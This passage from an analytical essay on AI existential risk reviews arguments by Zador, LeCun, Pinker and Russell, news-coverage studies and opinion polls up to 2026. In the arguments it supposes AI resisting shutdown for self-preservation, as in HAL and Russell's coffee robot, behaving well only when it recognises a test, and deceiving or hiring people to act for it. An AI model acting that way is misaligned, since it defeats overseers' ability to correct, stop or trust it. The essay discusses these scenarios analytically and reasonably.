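Zador and LeCun's description of HAL, the computer in *2001*, shows the gap. They write that HAL turns on the crew "in an act of self-preservation", but HAL's stated reason is its mission. Its survival is therefore an instrumental goal, which can arise without being built in or evolved.

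Their other safeguard is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Asimov wrote stories for decades about how such laws go wrong. A robot that took the second half literally would have reason to confiscate cigarettes, and to resist being switched off while a person was in danger. The computer in *Colossus* also justifies its rule by the harm it prevents.

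Zador and LeCun accept that AI may bring misuse and social harm, but they deny that people will lose control of it. They think people will almost certainly turn it into weapons, they cite an estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs may eventually disappear, and they worry about inequality and about risks that nobody has thought of. Even in the worst case, they write, the robots will remain under our command, and "we will have only ourselves to blame". They also write that worry about the Terminator distracts people from the real risks, but they offer no evidence for this.

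### Pinker's argument and the replies

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made a related argument a year earlier in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* in the Spring 2018 issue of Popular Science. He too separates intelligence from motivation, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle.

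He then argues that intelligence is a collection of separate skills rather than a single quantity that can grow without limit and solve any problem. Each skill depends on knowledge of its own field, which a machine would have to gain by trying things out in the world, and that takes time however fast it can calculate. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better chip in an instant but then needs factories, power plants and materials from around the world to make it.

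That is a serious objection to stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful overnight. It is weaker against slower routes to loss of control, in which people supply the factories and electricity because the machine is useful to them. Some of Pinker's supporting claims also look doubtful now. He knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as versatile as a person, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both already announced that aim. His description of the programs of the day as idiot savants was fairly accurate, but he also called the concept of general intelligence in machines "barely coherent".

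Unlike Zador and LeCun, Pinker also answers Bostrom's worry about badly chosen aims. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town because nobody mentioned the town. Pinker thinks such scenarios are self-refuting. They require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its owners meant. He argues that understanding a request in context is part of intelligence.

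Pinker's first point, that beliefs are separate from desires, undermines his last one, because knowledge of what the owners meant is a belief. A con artist usually understands very well what his victims want. A machine could likewise understand that nobody wanted the town flooded and still hold the water level, if its training had rewarded it only for the level. Pinker can fairly claim that clumsy misunderstandings become less likely as machines improve. Current chatbots correctly interpret "kill the light", one of his examples, as a request to turn the light off rather than shoot it with a pistol.

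His point about testing is stronger. Engineers develop most technology in small steps, correcting it as they go, and they usually find dangerous faults early, when they are still easy to fix. The researchers who moved the coin in the game that Bengio and colleagues describe found the program's fault this way. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise a test and behave well during it. In 2018 no such machine existed, so this was speculation, and a reader could reasonably give it little weight.

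Pinker ends this part of his argument with Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes the remark as reassurance that AI developers will routinely attend to safety, but Russell meant it as a criticism of colleagues who were treating safety as somebody else's specialty.

Russell also answered Zador and LeCun directly, in a public exchange on Facebook that autumn. He described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off and it can prevent this, its best plan for getting the coffee includes doing so, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. His argument now depended on the good sense of the people who design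 machines, rather than on evolution and the nature of the machines themselves.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had identified the same problem before either essay appeared. Nelson's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* quotes him as writing that intelligence does not automatically lead to world domination, and that the real trouble is people's complete inability, so far, to foresee or regulate later developments. Marcus did not expect superintelligent machines soon, but he noted that computers can do damage without being superintelligent, as in a stock-market flash crash.

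Bostrom, Russell, Pinker, Zador and LeCun fall into two camps, but all hold that intelligence does not bring a lust for power with it. Most of the *Scientific American* essay is a defense of this point. The camps disagree about whether developers will choose a powerful system's aims well enough, and test them thoroughly enough, before they depend on it. Studying elephants cannot settle this disagreement. The record of engineers and companies is more relevant, but in 2019 it contained no case of the kind in dispute.

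### What the newspapers printed

Many computer scientists complain privately that news coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an article for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Researchers who counted articles found that the coverage was quite different.

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched all of the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns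 from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was that people would lose control of powerful AI.

In most years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, well before Bostrom's book. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. This concern can appear in a growing minority of articles while most remain optimistic.

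The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control, which the workers found across thirty years of coverage. Because there were so few, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers marked it. They checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have eliminated the false labels there but missed 41 per cent of the true cases. They also trained a program to recognise the worry about loss of control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The worry became more common there too, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to the *Times*, though people who post about AI on Reddit are not representative of the general public.

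*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The outlets often repeated companies' claims about their products and seldom mentioned disputes about AI's effects. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

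Coverage in Germany was similar. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, used a program to group 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 into topics by which words occurred together. Business topics made up about a third of the coverage, while the topic containing most of the utopias and dystopias made up under 3 per cent. In 2023, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI coverage and, as Nielsen reports, found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them.

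Coverage looks less optimistic in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which examines the year from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected all 208 articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that had AI as a central subject. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 points, generally with high agreement. Benefits predominated in 46 per cent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 per cent. Few articles made grand promises, and somewhat more focused on unfulfilled ones, such as a *New York Times* report on the faded ambitions of IBM's Watson system. Vicsek and colleagues call the tone cautious.

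Their result conflicts less with the review than the adjectives suggest. Articles that stressed benefits were still the larger group. By caution, Vicsek and colleagues mean mainly that the papers wrote about present uses without promising a revolution, and an article can do that and be favourable. The choice of papers also matters a great deal:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
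|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |

Without *The Wall Street Journal*, costs lead by 46 per cent to 34. A review of many kinds of outlet, including business and regional papers, will probably find more enthusiasm than a study of two liberal newspapers that often criticise technology companies.

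The year was also unusual, because the number of articles about AI in these three papers had peaked in 2019 and then fallen, and journalists were comparing the promises of the boom with the products. Most of the studies in the review probably cover the boom. The coding matters too, because Vicsek and colleagues counted any difficulty as a cost. The most common cost, in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. Nobody has applied the same coding rules to both sets of articles, so how much each of these factors contributes is unknown.

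Whom an article quotes also seems to affect its framing. Benefits predominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Some of that gap must come from the kind of story, since reporters covering a product launch will naturally call the company.

Little of the criticism concerned danger. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and then usually in complaints about hype. A regular reader of these papers would have learned that AI was biased, intrusive and clumsier than its makers claimed. This gave the reader good grounds to be sceptical of companies, but also a reason to discount warnings about very capable machines, much as Eisenberg's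 account of the letter-reading machine in *Harper's* would have done in 1965. Vicsek and colleagues similarly suggest that a focus on present limits may lead readers to expect little change.

### "It is science fiction"

If newspapers seldom described a machine takeover, most people must have got the idea elsewhere, probably from films. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, which summarised a series of workshops with researchers and writers. The participants thought that English-language stories about AI concentrate too much on humanoid machines and on extremes of hope and fear. They worried that this inflates expectations and anxieties, and draws public debate towards robot rebellions and away from systems already in use. These were the opinions of specialists in literature, history and computing, and the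 workshops did not measure any effect on audiences.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal ran a nationally representative survey in Britain. They first asked what AI is. Of the respondents, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. They then presented eight common stories about the future. Four were hopeful, such as longer lives and freedom from work, and four were the matching fears, such as people becoming obsolete or machines rising up. Respondents knew the stories about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight stories produced more excitement than concern.

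The survey shows that the stories are familiar and that most of them worry people, but not that fiction caused the worry. It did not compare people who watch such films with people who don't, and someone who has never seen one could still worry on first hearing that machines might make him obsolete.

There is some other evidence that people confuse AI with robots. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that, in a survey for the Royal Society, people in Britain were more afraid of AI in household robots and driverless cars than of AI that predicts crimes or diagnoses diseases. Films may have taught them this, but the difference might be common sense, since a heavy machine in the kitchen can hurt somebody in a way that a diagnostic program cannot.

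Writers often describe the opposite effect, in which people dismiss a danger because they know it from films. The headlines of the Sophos and *Scientific American* pieces both rely on it. Pinker writes that evil robots had come "to seem too kitschy to take seriously". Hawking and his colleagues expected the same reaction in 2014 and tried to prevent it. But these writers were guessing about their readers. None of the surveys of this period asked people who rejected the danger whether films were the reason.

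Fiction may well both frighten people about AI and lead them to dismiss the risk, and it might do both to the same person. The evidence for either effect is weak, and one result counts slightly against a simple link between science fiction and worry about AI. In the *New York Times* archive, Fast and Horvitz found that the association between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, while worry about loss of control grew most in later years. The later worry therefore grew without more talk of science fiction alongside it.

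Dismissing fears of AI as science fiction is partly reasonable. Screenwriters choose dangers that look exciting, and a computer quietly maximising the wrong number does not. If Ruth's neighbour has never heard any reason to fear AI except films, he is right to give the fear little weight, and he is also right that millions of frightened cinema-goers are not evidence. But a story about a danger doesn't count against the danger being real. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs were later built. The neighbour could fairly set aside the hatred, the skull and the red eyes, then ask whether anything is left of the warning. Nearly all of Wiener's warning is left, because he published his war-game argument eight years before HAL appeared on screen and it contains no robots.

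### Opinion in 2018

The best American survey of the period is now dated, but it provides a baseline for later changes. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018 for GovAI, a research group then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. More than eight in ten agreed that AI or robots needed careful management.

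Before answering any of those questions, respondents rated global risks, which Zhang and Dafoe defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each person saw five of 15 risks and estimated how likely each was within ten years and how severe it would be. Respondents rated natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather as both likely and severe, and weapons of mass destruction as the most severe. They placed harm from AI among the less likely and less severe risks, along with harm from synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. They thought harm from AI would be about as severe as a failure to address climate change, but less likely.

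The ranking is more reliable than the estimates it is based on. Taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the 15 catastrophes would happen within the decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that many people chose an answer near the middle of the scale.

GovAI offers two explanations for AI's low place on the chart. The average American may not have considered AI a substantial danger, or may have considered it one but expected the harm to come after the ten-year period. A later question supports the second explanation. Asked about machines that could do nearly all human work better than people, 12 per cent of respondents expected the result to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21 per cent expected it to be bad on balance. This is a minority, but a much larger one than AI's place on the chart would suggest. But the median respondent also put the chance of such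 machines within ten years at about 54 per cent, so the second explanation requires people to have expected the machines soon and the disaster later. That is possible, but it is just as likely that many had never connected the two questions.

Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that in a British Science Association poll two years earlier than the last, 36 per cent of respondents said AI threatens the long-term survival of humanity. The gap between this figure and the 12 per cent may come at least partly from the questions. People can agree that something poses a threat without expecting the worst, and the British question set no time limit.

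Many of the Americans who rated AI also had a narrow idea of what it includes. When Zhang and Dafoe listed products and asked which used AI, most people picked driverless cars and social robots. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, though all of these used AI.

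## 2023: the extinction warning and the reasons people gave for rejecting it

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anybody could use, in November 2022. At first the news was about copyright in AI-made pictures and students who had chatbots write their essays. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) dates the change in tone to February 2023, when *The New York Times* put columnist Kevin Roose's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new chatbot on the front page.

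On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

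The best-known warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The one-sentence statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites *Time*'s cover of 12 June, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word.

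The one-sentence warning contains no mechanism, date or probability. That made it easy for people with different worries to sign, but doubters had to guess which specific claim they were rejecting.

### Two surveys about one sentence

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June whether they agreed with the sentence. It estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral.

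The respondents were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the population in age, education, party and other characteristics. For example, if 70 per cent of graduates and 50 per cent of non-graduates agree, and graduates make up half the volunteers but only a third of adults, the adjustment lowers the overall figure from 60 per cent to about 57. Adjusting doesn't help if people who join such websites think differently from others of the same age, education and party.

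Despite this agreement, an estimated 68 per cent worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, barely fewer than the 71 per cent in April. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half gave 15 per cent or more, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent said zero. In the April survey, which offered verbal answers instead of numbers, 66 per cent had called extinction "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two months, so much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked.

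For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation asked 1,101 new volunteers whether they agreed with the sentence and had them briefly explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed, which is 31.1 per cent (Rethink Priorities prints 31.2). Two researchers sorted their explanations into themes:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | People, about | Share of all 1,101 |
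|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | 7.3% |
| Not yet a threat | 21.6% | 74 | 6.7% |
| People will control it | 8.8% | 30 | 2.7% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 17 | 1.5% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | 0.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 | 0.2% |

One explanation could count under several themes, so the first column adds up to more than 100 per cent. Rethink Priorities did not weight this sample, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. The second researcher reviewed the first one's work, so the two did not judge independently. Rethink Priorities published no measure of how often they differed. The order of the top three reasons and the low numbers at the bottom are probably reliable, but small differences mean little.

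The percentages are also easy to misquote. Rethink Priorities' press summary, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, gives 23 per cent as the share "of respondents" who rejected extinction, but the figure is a share of those who disagreed with the warning. When a reader online took it to mean that only 23 per cent of people disbelieve in the danger, David Moss of Rethink Priorities explained the mistake. People who reject the danger may give another reason for disagreeing with the warning, or even agree with it.

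This survey gives little support to the idea that lay people still typically dismiss the danger because they trust the makers of machines to stay in charge, as Wiener thought the man in the street did in 1960. Only 8.8 per cent of the 31.2 per cent who disagreed mentioned control. That is 30 people, under 3 per cent of everyone asked, and some of them meant regulation. Of the ten comments that Rethink Priorities prints under this theme, only one mentions shutting the computer off, and its writer admits to not fully understanding AI.

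However, an open-ended question only shows what people thought of and bothered to type. Ruth's neighbour might write "That won't happen" because he takes it for granted that somebody would switch the AI off. The researchers coded only what people wrote, so they would have counted him under "AI will not cause extinction". They also did not code the explanations of people who agreed with the sentence, many of whom may trust the off switch too. And Rethink Priorities cautions that people may invent reasons for an opinion they hold on other grounds. A pollster would have to ask about the off switch to find out how many people believe in it.

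The same caution applies to the ten people who mentioned science fiction. Hawking and his colleagues had feared that films would make the warning look silly, but hardly anyone here gave that as a reason. Some who mentioned films were explaining why other people were afraid.

The sentence's wording also invited the most common objection, that other problems come first. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Somebody who objects to the comparison with nuclear war may still want strict rules for AI, so Rethink Priorities suggests testing versions without the comparison, or without the word "extinction". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) goes further and argues that talking directly about the most severe risks will not build the movement needed to reduce them. Neither survey can test these ideas, because all the respondents read the same sentence.

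### "Not yet"

One respondent could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that "here we are 39 years later". Both objections had some merit, because the AI of 2023 could not have caused extinction, and Bengio and colleagues judged that even systems studied before December 2025 could not cause a loss of control.

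But this doesn't show that people can ignore the danger for now. People who favor waiting argue that nobody knows what a dangerous system will look like, so precautions designed today may not work on it. They add that the money could go to hospitals in the meantime, and that people will know more later. Their argument assumes that there will be a clear warning and enough time to prepare after it. Suppose a country needs five years to write laws, train inspectors and develop reliable tests. It can wait up to five years if the danger is ten years away, but if it starts only two years before the danger arrives, it will finish three years too late.

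The crucial question is therefore how much time is left, and forecasters in 2026 disagree about it by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and both use a demanding definition. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent, according to The Decoder. Clark has inside knowledge, but his company profits when people expect rapid progress.

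Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon's prediction about chess was thirty years too early. But according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and a single contest is weak evidence about the rest of the field. Even so, the slow forecasts are not very reassuring, since a respondent who was 30 in 2023 will be only 57 in 2050.

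### "It has no feelings" and "it has no body"

Seventeen people wrote that AI was not intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do such harm. The doubts about intelligence and independence concern what machines can do, so people can recheck them as machines improve, but the doubt about consciousness might hold however capable machines became. One respondent saw no reason for AI to take over, since it does not "experience actual emotion". This is a sensible inference from people and animals, whose ambition, fear and greed all come with feelings.

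Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had answered it in *Time* that April. In a passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, he argued that a highly competent machine with the wrong goals was the more likely cause of extinction, and that it would need neither malice nor consciousness. Like Wiener's war game, this shows that a machine without feelings could be dangerous, but not that anyone will build one that is both competent enough and misaligned.

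Zador and LeCun had thought machines safe because they never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among AI systems might have a similar effect to evolution in animals, favouring selfish systems that preserve themselves. But companies do much of the selecting, and customers generally stop paying for software that disobeys them. Competition would therefore favour self-preservation mainly where disobedience was hard to notice or came with much better results.

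News coverage may have encouraged people to judge the danger of AI by whether it is conscious. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, and for weeks journalists discussed whether software could have feelings. Most concluded, reasonably, that it could not. As with Rosenblatt's essay in the 1980s, a reader could easily infer from this that AI was not dangerous.

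Only two people mentioned that AI has no body, and one of them asked how it could cause extinction without one. The question is fair, and the one-sentence statement doesn't answer it. Software can do harm by getting people to act for it. A fraudster can empty a pensioner's account from another continent, and a program with money and an email address could hire people or deceive them. Computers also run pumps, power grids and laboratory equipment. But killing everybody would take far more than a few such harms, and a machine without a body depends on people to supply its electricity and repair its hardware. Like Pinker's point about chip factories, the objection is therefore much stronger against a sudden takeover than against a slow one.

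### "The benefits are larger"

Thirty people mentioned benefits, but not all of them rejected the warning. One thought AI needed control "like nuclear weapons" and could still improve daily life, while others just disliked the gloom.

The benefits of AI are a serious argument against acting on the warning. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) list earlier diagnosis of disease, faster drug discovery and DeepMind's public database of predicted protein structures. If such work saves lives, more people will die if it is delayed. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent, arguing that fear of nuclear weapons spread to power stations and held back cheap energy for decades, and that closing plants now causes more deaths than it prevents.

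The argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that faster progress in AI would save a million lives a year, so a six-month pause would lead to 500,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16,000. That is about a sixtieth of the 0.38 per cent chance that superforecasters gave in the 2022 study. Someone who accepts even that low figure and still opposes a pause therefore has to argue that it would hardly reduce the risk. They might be right, because less careful developers could use the time to catch up. They might also distrust any calculation in which a tiny, unmeasurable probability, multiplied by eight billion, outweighs patients who are ill now.

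A government could often restrict the most powerful AI systems and still keep much of AI's benefit to medicine and science. Most of the medical and scientific tools that Hilliard and colleagues praise do one job, such as finding tumours in scans. The pause letter concerned general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which a government could restrict without affecting those tools. But restricting general systems would mean giving up medical benefits if the most powerful ones also turn out to be the best at medicine.

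### The charge of panic

Some critics discount the warnings because of how they spread and who spreads them. Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Thierer and Barkley, who work at think tanks, call the events of 2023 a "technopanic", an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. They object to rhetoric that frightens people into extreme measures, but they grant that AI can do real harm and that many critics of AI argue soberly.

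Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that alarm attracts readers, so editors compete to print more of it, and politicians react to what frightened voters read. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that an article on worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. State legislators in the United States had introduced over 90 bills on AI by the middle of 2023, and nearly 600 by April 2024. Proposed remedies included Yudkowsky's air strikes and a plan to confine all work on "God-like" AI to one secure site. The British government put the plan's author in charge of its AI taskforce in June 2023. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that such measures would stifle useful inventions and give governments dangerous powers. They expect panics to fade as people get used to a technology, as happened with electricity.

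Their history is selective. People panicked about electricity, but they also ignored early warnings about asbestos, and a list of false alarms can't show whether a new warning is false. Their other precedent is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1951 predicted the end of human life before the century was out unless a single government held all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, but governments had acted to prevent nuclear war by signing treaties, inspecting one another's facilities and keeping uranium under guard.

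Much of the evidence for a panic is about headlines. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that existential risk gets most of the attention. Allaham and colleagues, whose sample covers these months, found it in only 7.24 per cent of the articles that reported any negative effect. Both could be right if a few alarming articles drew huge numbers of readers, but a handful of editors' remarks about popular stories aren't enough to show that. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite new bills and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but many of the bills had nothing to do with extinction, and the ban was about privacy.

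The public did not behave as if it were panicking either, since two-thirds of Americans hardly worried about AI from day to day. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Monmouth University polls in which the share of respondents worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll on 15 February, a day before Roose's article and five weeks before the pause letter, so neither can explain the rise. Their account fits better with Pew's finding that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The warnings came out during those months, but most people also first encountered chatbots then.

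Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the remedies. None of the proposals to nationalise or confine AI research explained how to persuade China to join, and anyone who wants worldwide surveillance of computing should have to show that it is less dangerous than AI. They are also right to be wary of counting signatures. The researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that most did not expect the apocalypse it described. Many were more worried about present problems, and one said he "disagreed with almost every line".

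### Warnings as advertising

A more cynical explanation is that frightening people sells software. Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* wrote in March 2023 that OpenAI benefits most if everybody believes its product can make or unmake the world. François Chollet, then at Google, agreed that fear makes a product look powerful. The AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury objected to companies claiming that their technology could kill everyone and that only they had the skill to prevent it. The linguist Emily Bender called the May statement "a media stunt" and thought it also distracted from harms AI was already causing.

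Some of the timing looks suspicious. *The New York Times* published a long profile of Anthropic's anxious employees on the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2. Fear can also help a company attract investors. An airline would gain nothing by warning passengers that its planes might crash, but an investor who hears that a technology could end the world may conclude that it could also make a great deal of money.

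The sales motive is a sound reason to discount what executives say. It doesn't apply to everyone who signed, because Hinton had just left Google to speak freely and Bengio worked at a university. It also doesn't explain where the argument came from, since Wiener made it in 1960 with nothing to sell. A sales motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to check the evidence instead of taking the seller's word.

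Weiss-Blatt is similarly suspicious of campaigners. She argues in Freethink that journalists seldom mention the wealthy donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have funded much of the work on existential risk. She asks reporters to explain who is giving the warnings, what ideas inform them and who funds them, rather than to denounce them. That would help readers, provided reporters ask the same questions about people who offer reassurance.

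### The proposal to lower the perceived threat

Hilliard and colleagues concentrate on the people who are alarmed rather than on those who spread alarm, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues blame. Two of the three people in Hilliard's group work at Holistic AI, an AI-governance company. In a review of other research that contains no new data, the three propose that fear of a takeover comes largely from films, negative news, lack of knowledge and little experience with AI. They recommend that developers explain and monitor their systems, that governments pass and enforce laws on AI, and that individuals learn about it and look for balanced reporting.

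Most of that would reduce the actual danger as well as the fear, and few people who signed the May statement would object to it. The diagnosis is weaker. Hilliard and colleagues point out that regular users of generative AI are almost twice as likely as non-users to be optimistic about it, but people who already like a technology are more likely to use it, so this doesn't show that use makes them optimistic. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed know far more about AI than the public, and their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was still 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey in which people who knew more about the arguments beforehand did not arrive with clearly higher or lower estimates than newcomers. The survey covered a self-selected audience of 89, so it is weak evidence about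 the country as a whole.

Hilliard and colleagues also call the threat low, citing the 2022 forecasts of 0.38 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from AI experts. Although those figures are low compared with *Time*'s cover, they are not low for a risk of everybody dying, since few people would board a plane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing.

Teaching people about AI might not calm them. Several respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey rejected the May statement because they believed AI does only what people program it to do, or that companies already control exactly what their chatbots produce. Correcting those beliefs would give them more reason to worry.

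## Why people who accept the danger rank it below others

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults which of a short list of possible causes of human extinction was the most likely. It estimated that 42 per cent of the population would pick nuclear war and only 4 per cent AI, which also ranked below climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Yet an estimated 67 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, and 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate it much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

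### Likelihood and priority

Later polls asked the question differently. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to think of three causes without giving them a list. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a poll of 1,101 American citizens, let respondents tick up to three.

| Poll | How people answered | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2023 | One cause from a list | 42% | 4% |
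| Britain, 2024 | Three causes, no list | 42% | 9% |
| United States, September 2025 | Up to three from a list | 51% | 12% |

The rise from 4 to 12 per cent doesn't show that Americans became more afraid of AI, because people choose more causes when they are allowed three. AI's rank is a better guide, and it hardly changed. In both American polls, AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. In 2025 it also ranked slightly below volcanoes and tsunamis, and below a religious apocalypse. YouGov did its interviews before the incidents of 2026, so the order may have changed since.

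All these polls measure what people think is likely. A poll reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, also covers voters' political priorities. Of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely and left AI off their list.

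By subtraction, about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everybody else. Rounding could put the 7 per cent anywhere between 4 and 11, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have little to do with whether a voter makes AI a priority. Some voters who expect extinction may expect it only in the distant future. In January 2022, YouGov found that 47 per cent of British adults thought humanity would last at least another thousand years.

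People express far more concern about AI when surveys don't make them choose between it and other problems. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Food prices worried 73 per cent.

AI has risen fast in one annual ranking of Americans' fears, but this seems to be partly because other fears shrank. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that in 2026, 51.9 per cent of Americans feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7 per cent that it would harm the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that both fears outranked climate change. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey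 of American Fears Wave 11*, the list for 2025, 49.2 per cent already feared AI replacing people at work, but that fear ranked only 17th. Among the fears that shrank, fear of corrupt officials fell from 69.1 per cent in 2025 to 61.1 per cent in 2026. Neither of the AI fears in the top ten concerns extinction.

### Dread and familiar software

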